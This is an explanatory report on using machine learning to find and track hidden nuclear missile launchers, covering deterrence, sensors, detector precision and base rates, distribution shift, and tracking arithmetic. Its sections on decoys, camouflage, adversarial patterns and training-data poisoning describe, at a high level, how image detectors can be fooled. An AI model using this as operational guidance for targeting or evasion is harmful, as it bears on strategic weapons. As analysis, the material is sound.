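# Machine learning in the search for nuclear forces: how it works, where it fails and what it risks

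## Why nuclear forces hide and what finding them involves

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several keep some of them on trucks and submarines, which move around so that an enemy will not know where to aim. Intelligence services look for these weapons with satellites, aircraft, radio receivers and underwater microphones. Those sensors now produce far more material than people can examine, so agencies have turned to machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to pick out objects of interest. The search matters beyond intelligence work because nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving an attack.

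### Second strike and the fear of losing it

States deter nuclear attack with the prospect of a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after being attacked. An enemy has little reason to strike first if it expects to lose its own cities whatever it hits. This reasoning fails if the first strike can destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Its extreme form is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate. A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, since a few surviving missiles can still destroy a few cities.

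States with smaller arsenals have more cause to worry. China has about 620 warheads, according to Federation of American Scientists figures cited in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 on deployed forces, with more in storage. The article summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers warned that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. The studies are good evidence of what worries Chinese planners, but they don't show that the United States can do this. China has meanwhile spread out its forces. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

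### How each kind of force survives

A missile in a silo, a reinforced underground shaft, cannot move, and rivals usually know its coordinates. Concrete helps protect it, and so does the number of silos, because an attacker must use at least one accurate warhead on each. Its owner can also fire it after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning.

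The United States keeps that option for its 400 silo-based missiles. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes the procedure. Satellites pick up the hot exhaust of the attacking missiles, and radars later detect the incoming warheads. US doctrine requires both reports, so that a fault in one kind of sensor cannot start a war by itself. The president has to give the order at least nine minutes before the first warhead arrives. For a Russian attack on the silos around Minot, North Dakota, that leaves about 14 minutes to decide after the radar report, or 2 minutes if the Russians use hypersonic gliders, which fly low and come into radar view late.

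Such an order passes through the nuclear command system, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules through which a state decides on nuclear use and orders it. Parts of this system have long been automated. In the late 1950s, a computer network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, combined data from hundreds of radars to direct the defence of North America against Soviet bombers, as McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that today's early-warning systems still use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and the United States is now modernising the whole command system.

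Bombers are as exposed as silos while they sit on their home runways. They survive by taking off, or by scattering to other airfields when a crisis begins. Commanders can also call bombers back after takeoff, which they can't do with a missile after launch.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour and depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. Bracken (2020) writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that since the 1990s mobile missiles have become the preferred nuclear weapon of nearly every nuclear state except the United States, because recent wars had shown repeatedly that precision weapons destroy fixed sites. That is too sweeping, since Britain has only submarines, but Russia, China and North Korea have put much of their effort into mobile missiles. Launchers can also be disguised. Fetter and Sankaran recount that in the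 1980s the Soviet Union worked on one that looked from outside like an ordinary articulated lorry, of which Soviet roads carried hundreds of thousands. Launchers are easiest to find before they leave their bases, and no country has ever sent out its whole mobile force, by Bracken's account.

Missile submarines, which carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, have the most room to hide. US submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, most of the world's ocean, while staying within range of targets in Russia. Water also blocks light and radar, so the satellites that can help find a missile truck are nearly useless against a submarine at depth. A submarine in port, however, is another easy target.

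### The steps of a search

An attacker must complete a series of tasks to destroy a mobile launcher. Sensors must collect data from the right place at the right time, and a person or a program must recognise the launcher in the data. The searchers must then track the launcher as it moves and report its position to people with the authority to act. Those people must decide whether to strike, and a weapon must arrive while the launcher is still within its reach.

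The target survives if any one of the six steps (collect, recognise, track, report, decide, strike) fails. If each step worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would work about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The 90% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why an excellent detector alone does not make the whole hunt reliable.

South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has published an unusually concrete version of the sequence. Its "kill chain" plan aims to destroy North Korean nuclear facilities and mobile nuclear missiles within 30 minutes, and allows one minute for satellites and reconnaissance aircraft to detect the threat, according to Yang's *A Quick Look at North Korea*. Five military satellites support the plan, one optical and infrared and four with radar. Together they can look for signs of a North Korean attack every two hours, UNITED24 Media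 reported after the fifth was launched. A launcher can come out of a tunnel, fire and go back in between two satellite passes, so detecting it within a minute requires another sensor to be watching the area already.

A launcher can also move while missiles are on their way. Fetter and Sankaran point out that long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target coordinates in flight, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the link. An attacker could instead hit every place the launcher might have reached. That would take at least several warheads, and up to a dozen, if the launcher is confined to a single road, and several dozen if it can switch roads or drive across country.

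### Where the data come from

Commercial optical satellites can already photograph details half a metre across, but all optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that hold for only about 30% of all hours over land. Radar imaging satellites work at night and through cloud, and the Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5–10 million each that resolve details of 25 centimetres. Aircraft and drones can carry cameras and radars closer to the target and stay longer, but they cannot fly over an enemy's territory in peacetime, and air defences can shoot them down in war. Several receivers can locate a radio transmitter by triangulating its signals, but only if the crew transmits. Sonar, the traditional means of finding submarines, detects either the submarine's own noise or the echo of a pulse.

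Weather limits how often satellites can photograph nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for 2021 at two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and found only 64 hours, or 0.7% of the year, in which a satellite could have photographed all four at once. For this reason, they attribute the threat to mobile forces to radar and don't regard even continuous optical coverage as a great danger to deterrence.

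### Why analysts want a trained program

The company Planet alone has more than 150 satellites that photograph the entire Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. No staff of analysts can search all those images for a few dozen trucks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said it had used AI to scan 12 million images in 2017. The appeal of a detector, a program trained to mark likely targets in images or signals, is that it can go through everything and leave analysts a short list.

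Most modern detectors are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value to the next layer. To train the network, people first label thousands or millions of images, for example as showing a launcher or a fuel truck. The weights start random, so the network's first answers are guesses. For each image, software compares the network's answer with the human label and computes an error, L. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts every weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After enough rounds, the network classifies the training images well and may also do so for new images of the same kind. AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of image recognition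 in 2012, went through 1.28 million images 90 times.

The finished detector gives each object a score, and its operators choose the score above which it raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more launchers but also flags more ordinary lorries. How useful the alerts are depends on recall (the share of real targets that the detector finds), precision (the share of its alerts that are real targets) and the base rate (how common real targets are among everything examined).

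Labelling is expensive. In September 2024 NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over up to seven years, the agency's largest to date. The startup Enabled Intelligence won it, as Breaking Defense reported in *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. The labels will help train programs to find targets in satellite and airborne images. Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with drone video, will also use them.

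### What is public about dedicated programmes

None of that is specifically nuclear. The best public account of a specifically nuclear programme is a Reuters article from June 2018, *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018). Drawing on budget documents and anonymous US officials, Stewart reported that the Pentagon had several classified projects to develop AI that would anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and would track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple funding for one of the projects, to $83 million in the following year, a sum that Stewart called relatively small.

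Sources also told Stewart about a pilot project on North Korea, which can hide its launchers in tunnels, forests and caves, and about an early prototype for tracking launchers that the military was already testing. The researchers were using the intelligence agencies' commercial cloud service to look for patterns and anomalies in large amounts of data, some of it from radar that penetrates foliage. The budget documents included plans to extend the launcher work to the rest of what the Pentagon calls its "4+1" problems (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups). China and Russia are the two countries whose second strike matters most to the United States. Some officials expected parts of the system to be viable in the early 2020s, while others in the government and Congress thought the effort was too limited.

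Little public information about the programme exists after that. In a September request to shift money between Pentagon accounts, the trade publication Inside Defense found $5 million for a classified project that "appears to be linked" to the effort. When Fetter and Sankaran published in December 2024, they still relied on the 2018 article for their account of the programme. People without access to classified information cannot tell whether the prototype became a working system, failed or was absorbed into a larger project. The lack of public information is weak evidence either way, because a working system would be at least as secret as a failed one.

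Bracken went further in 2020 and wrote that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in the hunt for mobile missiles, though with different targets. In Bracken's account, the United States focused on missiles in North Korea, Iran and other places, China on ships and aircraft, and Russia on NATO's ability to move forces into eastern Europe. Bracken added that the plans were highly secret everywhere, which makes the claim hard to check. The US Air Force also has a $99 million project, which Army Recognition dates to July 2024, whose stated aim is to build AI for tracking targets in general. Software that follows a tank might also follow a missile launcher, but that is an inference from what the technology could do.

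South Korea's efforts are better documented publicly. In *South Korea company fuses AI with imagery to detect ballistic missiles*, Demarest reports that the company SI Analytics has described a project that uses AI and images from several commercial satellite operators to pick out North Korean missiles, launchers and supporting sites, with experts verifying the findings before anyone passes them on. The South Korean military is also moving to build an AI platform for satellite and map data that would cover surveillance, target identification and damage assessment, as Dawn reported in *South Korean military to integrate satellite, geospatial data* (2026). Neither account gives a figure for how often these efforts find launchers that are trying to hide.

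In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (June 2026) judged that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work on it continued, for example in the cybersecurity of the nuclear command system, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. This is reassuring about machines in the chain of nuclear command but less reassuring for anyone who hides missiles, because the search for a launcher is mostly intelligence analysis, one of the Pentagon's priorities for AI.

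## Recognising a missile launcher in an image

Laboratory detectors recognise vehicles very well in images that resemble their training examples, but much worse when the place, the viewing angle or the vehicle is new. A search for hidden launchers is likely to involve all three. Launchers are also so rare among lorries that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

### From satellite image to alert

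A satellite image of a whole province is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles. The best public example is *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), a University of Missouri study that divided a stretch of coast into about 66,000 tiles, each 1,280 metres square. The researchers then cut each tile into 289 squares of 256 by 256 pixels, with each pixel one metre across. Neighbouring squares overlapped by 75%, so that a site on the edge of one square would lie nearer the middle of another.

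The network turns the pixels of each square into features. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter multiplies each pixel beneath it by a weight and adds up the products, and the sum is large wherever the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as a bright edge. Later layers apply more filters to these results and respond to larger combinations, perhaps a corner, then a cab or a ring of launch pads. Engineers used to design such features by hand, but training now produces them by adjusting the weights as described earlier. The Missouri network had 100 layers of filters, and its starting weights came from training on 1.2 million ordinary photographs.

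That network gave each square a single score. Vehicle detectors usually draw boxes as well. In the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once", from 2016), one network predicts boxes around possible objects and the probability that each box contains each kind of object. Several boxes often surround the same lorry, so software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. A newer family, DETR, predicts the whole set of objects at once and doesn't need this deletion step (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*).

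The last layer converts raw outputs into scores. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw outputs for the possible answers, for example "launcher" and "other vehicle", the usual formula for the score of answer i is:

score(i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which makes them look like probabilities. Marcum and colleagues judged that an alert threshold of 50% would produce far too many false positives, so they set it at 99%.

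Of the 19.7 million squares, 9,278 passed the Missouri threshold. Software merged neighbouring squares into 2,079 candidate places and ranked them. A human reviewer did the last step, going down the list and pressing one key to accept a candidate or another to reject it.

### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

A detector's results fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are real targets that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are real targets that it misses. False positives (FP) are other objects that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are other objects that it correctly ignores. The standard measures follow from these counts:

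- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is even smaller.

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 large vehicles and 100 of them are missile launchers, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 95 of the launchers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 other vehicles. Its precision is 95 / 1,095, just under 9%, so more than nine alerts in ten are wrong. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of the vehicles and would find no launchers.

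A second check with the same recall and false-alarm rate can raise precision to 99% if its errors are independent of the first detector's, meaning that a lorry wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. The second check would pass 95% of the 95 launchers, about 90, and 0.1% of the 1,000 false alerts, which is one vehicle. The search would then miss about 10 launchers instead of 5.

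A second check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the second program learned from the same pictures and examines the same image, it may mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher for the same reason the first did. Real pairs of checks share some mistakes but not all, and even a small overlap undermines the benefit of checking twice.

| Checks | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Launchers missed | Precision |
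|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | about 1,000 | 5 | 9% |
| Second check, independent errors | 90 | 1 | 10 | 99% |
| Second check, repeats 10% of the false alarms | 90 | about 100 | 10 | 47% |
| Second check, identical errors | 95 | about 1,000 | 5 | 9% |

The importance of low precision depends on how the alerts are used. A team of analysts can review 1,095 alerts in a day, but a commander who had to aim at every alert would need more than ten times as many weapons as there are launchers.

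### The Missouri search

The Missouri results show the same arithmetic in a real search. The network processed 88,640 square kilometres of a search area on China's south-eastern coast, opposite Taiwan. The area contained 16 air-defence sites, 14 of them on a public list. To measure what the software added, Marcum and colleagues first had three students search by eye. The students had an average of about 700 hours' experience with satellite images, and their searches took 60 hours on average. Four novices then reviewed the network's candidates in an average of 42 minutes, about 81 times faster after adjusting for a small difference in area.

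The two groups were almost equally accurate, with recall of 85% for the students and 86% for the novices, and precision of 95% for both. Two more experienced reviewers, also working from the candidates, each found 15 sites and raised no false alarms. The searchers also found two sites missing from the public list.

The 42 minutes covers only human labour. The network needed about 13 hours to process the images, after about a day of preparation and training. The recall figures are also a little high, because the total of 16 includes only the listed sites and those the searchers found, so a site that everyone overlooked would not count as a miss.

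The network gave one real site a score of 99.999%, but the software that merged detections discarded it as a stray because no neighbouring square had passed the threshold, so it never reached the candidate list. One novice rejected four real sites that were on the list. Reviewers went through 2,079 candidates in 42 minutes, spending little more than a second on each.

Before human review, the list contained 15 real sites among 2,079 candidates, a precision of 0.7%. Three years later, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), from the same laboratory, calculated in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* that a detector with 99% accuracy on test images would still make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres if it examined half-metre imagery in small overlapping squares. Their newer network produced only 354 candidates, which included all 16 real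 sites and 338 false ones.

They then added a second check. Other networks searched each candidate for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and a small network combined the results. The best version that kept all 16 sites cut the false candidates from 338 to 39, which raised precision from 4.5% to 29%. A stricter version left 11 false candidates but lost a real site. The improvement was far short of the thousandfold cut in the invented example. One likely reason is that the second check used optical images of the same places, so its errors were not independent. The researchers also tried more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites, so the best one would probably do worse in a new region.

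### Why vehicles are harder than sites

An air-defence site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring, with roads between them. At one pixel per metre, a site 250 metres across covers about 50,000 pixels, whereas a lorry-mounted launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 60. The site also does not move, so searchers can use an archive image from last year or wait for a cloudless one, but a launcher may have left before anyone looks at the picture.

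Marcum and colleagues labelled a place as a site if it had several launch areas and related features, such as radar platforms or military vehicles, in a recognisable pattern. They didn't require a launcher to be visible, because crews routinely move launchers between sites or store them in nearby buildings.

Cannaday and colleagues trained networks on 2,733 examples of launcher vehicles, and recall in tests was between 97.5% and 99.7%. All the examples came from known air-defence sites, where launchers usually stand on or near pads. The lower figure came from the version whose training set included empty pads and missiles as negative examples, which forced the network to distinguish the vehicle from its surroundings. In the wider search, that kind of training tended to lower recall. The networks had therefore probably learned to recognise launchers partly by their pads, which are absent when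 a launcher is on a forest road.

A vehicle's shape may not reveal its purpose either. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, point out that a detector has to pick out vehicles by their function, which is to carry and fire nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union planned to exploit this difficulty with a launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry.

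### New places, angles and vehicles

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, often lowers accuracy. Several recent tests measured by how much.

Liezenga and colleagues, from European research institutes and arms companies, tested eight families of detector that had learned from civilian pictures. Their 3,316 test frames came from drones and ground cameras in France and Norway. Many showed tanks, howitzers and armoured carriers, sometimes behind trees or in snow. No outsider had access to these images, so no detector could have seen them in training. The task was easy in one respect, since a detector only had to mark "person" or "vehicle" and did not have to name the type. Even so, the best model only approached 30% on average precision, a measure that combines precision at many levels of recall and rewards accurate boxes. (A score of 30% does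 not mean that it found 30% of the vehicles.)

Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial images but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Small objects seen from above remained hard for every model. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

Detectors for ordinary cars have the same problem when the landscape changes. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses aerial images from New Zealand, Utah and elsewhere, and describes how a detector trained on one region fails to generalise to another, where the roads, lighting, camera angle and vehicles differ. Without extra training, general-purpose models such as Gemini also did poorly at spotting cars from the air, although those were 2025 versions and newer ones may do better. A change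 of setting can badly reduce precision as well as recall. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of heat images of small drones, the share of alerts that were false on one set of videos rose from 3% to 76% when the detector was trained on a different set.

Radar matters more than optical imagery in the hunt for mobile missiles, and its images change more with viewpoint. A radar image records echoes, and the brightest come from edges, corners and flat metal facing the sensor. According to the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even fairly small changes in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the image.

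The largest public test of this kind is *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. A drone carried the radar over city streets, a factory, woodland and open ground. The test measured how well ten recognition methods identified the type of vehicle in small images, each showing a single vehicle. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of ten methods |
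|---|---|
| None (random split of the same images) | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Radar looks down at steeper angles | 43.1% |
| Built-up or wooded scenes instead of open ground | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0% |

The networks stayed accurate when the radar settings changed, but not when the place or viewpoint did. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found part of the reason by erasing the vehicles. On an older set of ten military vehicle types, where networks score about 99%, Shaya blanked out the middle of every image and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time. On the newer civilian set, the figure was 63%. The ground around each vehicle contained clues to its type,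 and the network had learned to use them.

Relying on the background lowers accuracy when the scene changes. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. When everything but the vehicle was erased, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A larger model with prior training on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem, and on familiar scenes it relied on the background even more. A detector whose training images showed launchers only on parade grounds or at bases could come to rely on the background in the same way, and its test scores would not reveal it.

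Shaya also measured how much an unfamiliar angle reduces accuracy, keeping the amount of training data constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

These percentages do not apply directly to a search for missile launchers. Telling apart 40 civilian models, some of them similar cars, is harder than telling a large launcher from a van, but the test was easier in that every image already contained a vehicle and the radar flew only a few hundred metres up. An intelligence service can also plan its flights and satellite passes to fill gaps in its imagery. But performance fell so much on new scenes, and with so many methods, that a detector's score on familiar images is a poor guide to how well it will work over another country.

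### Too few launchers to learn from

The obvious remedy is to train on pictures of launchers in the field, but there are few of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a collection of images from public sources that covers 18 types of military vehicle, mostly in clear pictures with the vehicle in the centre. A more realistic set, taken from three videos of the war in Ukraine, has 289 samples. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) describes a collection of satellite and aerial images that groups vehicles into five broad classes, such as "large military vehicles", with none for missile launchers.

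Intelligence agencies presumably hold many more pictures, and NGA's large labelling contract should add to what they can use. But a state has only dozens or hundreds of launchers and shows them mainly on parade, at bases and in exercises, so there are hardly any pictures of launchers in their wartime hiding places.

Loss and Johnson argue that this imbalance affects the detector itself. If lorries vastly outnumber launchers in training, a network can reduce its total error by almost never labelling anything a launcher, and so miss real ones. Engineers can counter this by giving errors on launchers more weight or by lowering the detection threshold, but false alarms then increase.

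A few good examples can be enough to train a network if the targets look alike. Marcum and colleagues had only 94 Chinese sites to train on. They mirrored, rotated and shifted each picture, and made black-and-white copies, until they had 893,376 versions. Average accuracy in testing was 98.2%, compared with 96.4% for a similar network that learned from 2,209 sites around the world and faced a more varied test. However, rotating a picture adds no new information about the target. It cannot show what a launcher looks like beneath a net, and a rotated radar image does not contain the echoes that the vehicle would return from another side.

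Synthetic images are another way to fill the gap. Fang and colleagues started with fully labelled aerial images from one region and images from a second region labelled only "vehicle" or "no vehicle". They fine-tuned an image generator on both sets and used it to create new images in the style of the second region. The generator's internal maps of which parts of an image correspond to the word for the vehicle helped them draw boxes around the synthetic vehicles. A detector trained on the results scored 4–23% higher in average precision than one trained on the first region alone.

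That is useful, but the method needs some real images of known vehicles in the new region, and these are missing for launchers hidden in North Korean valleys. Artificial images also differ from real ones in ways that a network can detect, a problem that *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes in an existing collection of synthetic aircraft images. Loss and Johnson add that crude artificial launchers can increase false alarms, because some real lorries will resemble them.

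### Why a high score can mislead

Every candidate on the 2017 Missouri list included squares with a score of at least 99%, yet fewer than 1% of the candidates were real missile sites. Much of the gap comes from the base rate. The network learned from a training set in which one place in five was a missile site, but such sites are far rarer in real countryside.

Suppose a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, is exactly right for the training mix, where the odds before the image is considered are 1 to 4. The image has therefore multiplied the odds by 396. Among the invented million vehicles, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the same image and score raise them to only about 0.04 to 1, a probability of roughly 4%. Operators can correct for this if they know the base rate, but an opponent's number of launchers in a given province is often what they are trying to find out.

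Unfamiliar vehicles also mislead a basic classifier, which cannot answer "none of these" because its scores must add up to 1. Shaya tested what happens when a reference library covers most vehicles at a certain radar angle but lacks a few. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly named only 9% of images of the missing vehicles and labelled 89.5% as vehicles in the library. Its accuracy on the vehicles in the library was 69%, so a user might well have thought the system was working. The network did better on the missing vehicles, at 22%, when no vehicle had training images at the test angle.

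A new type of launcher could therefore appear in a report as a crane or a fuel truck. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The operators know the angle of every radar image, so software can compare it with the closest angle in the library for each vehicle type and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The same check would not work for camouflage nets, because nobody has an equivalent measure of how unusual a net is.

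### Decoys, camouflage and misleading patterns

People who hide launchers can exploit these weaknesses. Netting, trees or a false body can make a launcher look unlike the training images, which lowers recall. Decoys lower precision by giving the detector more objects to flag wrongly. Suppose the invented example also included 300 decoys, each passing each check as often as a real launcher does. After two otherwise independent checks, about 90 launchers, 271 decoys and one ordinary lorry would remain, and precision would fall from 99% to 25%.

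Decoys can be convincing. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) quotes the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that most of the supposed Iraqi launchers hit from the air, and perhaps all, were decoys or other objects. Some were tanker lorries with the same infrared and radar signatures as launchers. These objects deceived aircrews, but a neural network given the same signals would have no more information than they did.

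In the *ATRNet-STAR* tests, after training on open ground, the best method correctly named 27.6% of the vehicles in woodland, and seven of the ten methods scored below 7%. Trees hid parts of the vehicles and added bright echoes of their own. Researchers usually simulate cover by blanking out part of an image, but real cover looked different, so a detector that passes the simulated test may still fail in a forest.

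Misleading patterns, by contrast, can leave the vehicle in plain view. Someone with a copy of the network can use the mathematics of training to calculate how each pixel, rather than each weight, affects the score, and then change the pixels in the way that lowers it most. The changes may look meaningless to a person. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues showed that this can work on physical objects. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a network read it as a speed limit sign in most frames filmed from an approaching car.

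Hiding a launcher this way would be harder. The sign filled much of the picture, but a lorry in a satellite image may cover a few dozen or a few hundred pixels, so only coarse patterns would show up. The pattern would also have to work from many angles and in different light, and its designer could not examine the classified network it was meant to fool. Paint barely changes a radar echo, so creating a false radar signature requires changing the shape or material.

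Loss and Johnson suggest that an opponent might instead interfere with the training data so that the network learns to make mistakes. This is easier to imagine when data come from open sources. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025), for example, used test videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, where anyone can post.

Engineers can defend against deception by retraining the network on correctly labelled pictures of known decoys, nets and patterns. This helps most against tricks that the searchers have already seen, and an opponent can save new ones for a war.

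A second type of sensor is often a better defence, because a pattern that confuses a camera does not usually confuse a radar, and a cheap plywood launcher may look right in a photograph but give the wrong radar echo. This is the independent second check from the invented example. It becomes less useful the more the decoy's builders have designed for both sensors, as the Gulf War signatures show. The two images also have to be taken close together in time, or the vehicle may move between them.

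It is difficult to test a detector against an opponent who hides. Searchers can estimate precision by checking a sample of their alerts, but to measure recall they would need to know where all the launchers were, including the ones they missed. They can stage exercises with their own vehicles and ideas of camouflage, but Loss and Johnson note that a strike on a nuclear force happens only once and allows no trial against the real target.

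## Keeping track of a launcher that moves

A correct alert shows where a launcher was when the sensor recorded it. The crew may drive off a minute later, and the searchers then need to find the launcher again before they lose it among other vehicles. How soon they can do that depends mostly on how many satellites and aircraft they have, so better software helps less with tracking than with recognition.

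### How a sighting goes out of date

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, give a typical launcher's speed as about 40 km/h. After a time t, a launcher moving at speed v can be up to vt from where it was last seen. If it can drive in any direction, it is somewhere in a circle of area π(vt)², so doubling the time quadruples the area to search. If it has to stay on one road, it is somewhere on a stretch of length 2vt, so doubling the time only doubles the length to search.

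| Time since the last look | Greatest distance at 40 km/h | Area if it can move freely | Length of road if it has only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² | 1.3 km |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 6.7 km |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² | 32 km |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,000 km² | 160 km |

Real launchers usually fall between the last two columns, and their weight matters a good deal. Long and Green (2015) point out in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it was suited only to certain roads and areas. China may have designed its DF-31 to avoid this problem. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) estimated from photographs and comparable vehicles that the loaded launcher weighs 55.7 tonnes, just under the 56.1 tonnes that Chinese rules allow on standard roads. Li suspects that the designers gave up some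 range and explosive power to stay below this limit, which lets the launcher use many more junctions.

### Revisit time and moving-target radar

Revisit time is the interval between two looks at the same place. A radar satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, but the Earth turns beneath it, so most of its orbits pass too far from any given country. Lieber and Press calculated that a typical radar satellite makes about 2.5 useful passes over North Korea per day. One satellite would therefore leave gaps of almost ten hours. Five would leave gaps of about two hours, which is also the interval South Korea reports for its five military satellites. These are averages, and some gaps will be longer unless the owners space the orbits evenly.

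Most radar satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to imitate a much larger antenna. The method works best when the scene stays still, and a moving lorry appears smeared or in the wrong place. Moving-target radar relies on the Doppler effect. The echo from an approaching vehicle has a slightly higher frequency than the echo from the ground around it, and software looks for that difference.

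The difference is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite moves almost 700 times as fast as the launcher, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A vehicle driving at right angles to the radar beam is harder to detect because its distance from the radar barely changes. Moving-target radar cannot detect a vehicle that has stopped, but ordinary radar imaging may still show it if it is not parked under a roof or trees.

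Aircraft and drones can look at the same road every few seconds for hours. In 1991, the US Air Force first used JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracked vehicles across a whole battlefield. But air defences and peacetime borders limit where aircraft and drones can fly.

### How software links sightings

Suppose a radar drone sees a lorry at kilometre 10 of a road, heading north at 40 km/h. Tracking software predicts that one minute later it will be near kilometre 10.67. When the next radar data arrive, the software considers only vehicles close to that point and scores each one on how well its position, speed and size fit. It does this for all the vehicles it is following and chooses the set of matches with the best total score, since two tracks cannot both continue with the same lorry. It then corrects its estimate:

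new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the radar measures kilometre 10.90 and K is 0.8, the new estimate is 10.85, and the cycle starts again. This correction step, called a Kalman filter, dates from 1960 and involves no machine learning. Neural networks help with the scoring. A network can be trained to turn each picture of a vehicle into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same vehicle produce similar lists and pictures of different vehicles produce different ones.

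When images are taken every few seconds, it is usually obvious which vehicle is the launcher, because it has moved only a few dozen metres between them. After a gap of 24 minutes, it could be anywhere on 32 kilometres of road. Suppose that stretch contains the launcher and nine lorries of similar size, and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the launcher before anyone compares the images. If the comparison makes the right vehicle 20 times as likely as each of the others, the software will pick it 20 / (20 + 9) of the time, or 69%. To reach 98%, the comparison would have to make it about 440 times as likely.

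### How a track breaks

Even if each link succeeds 98% of the time, tracking a launcher will probably fail within a day. A day contains 60 intervals of 24 minutes, and if failures are independent, the chance that all 60 links hold is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The chance of following 20 launchers for a whole day without losing any would be about 1 in 30 billion. Raising that chance to 90% would require each link to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

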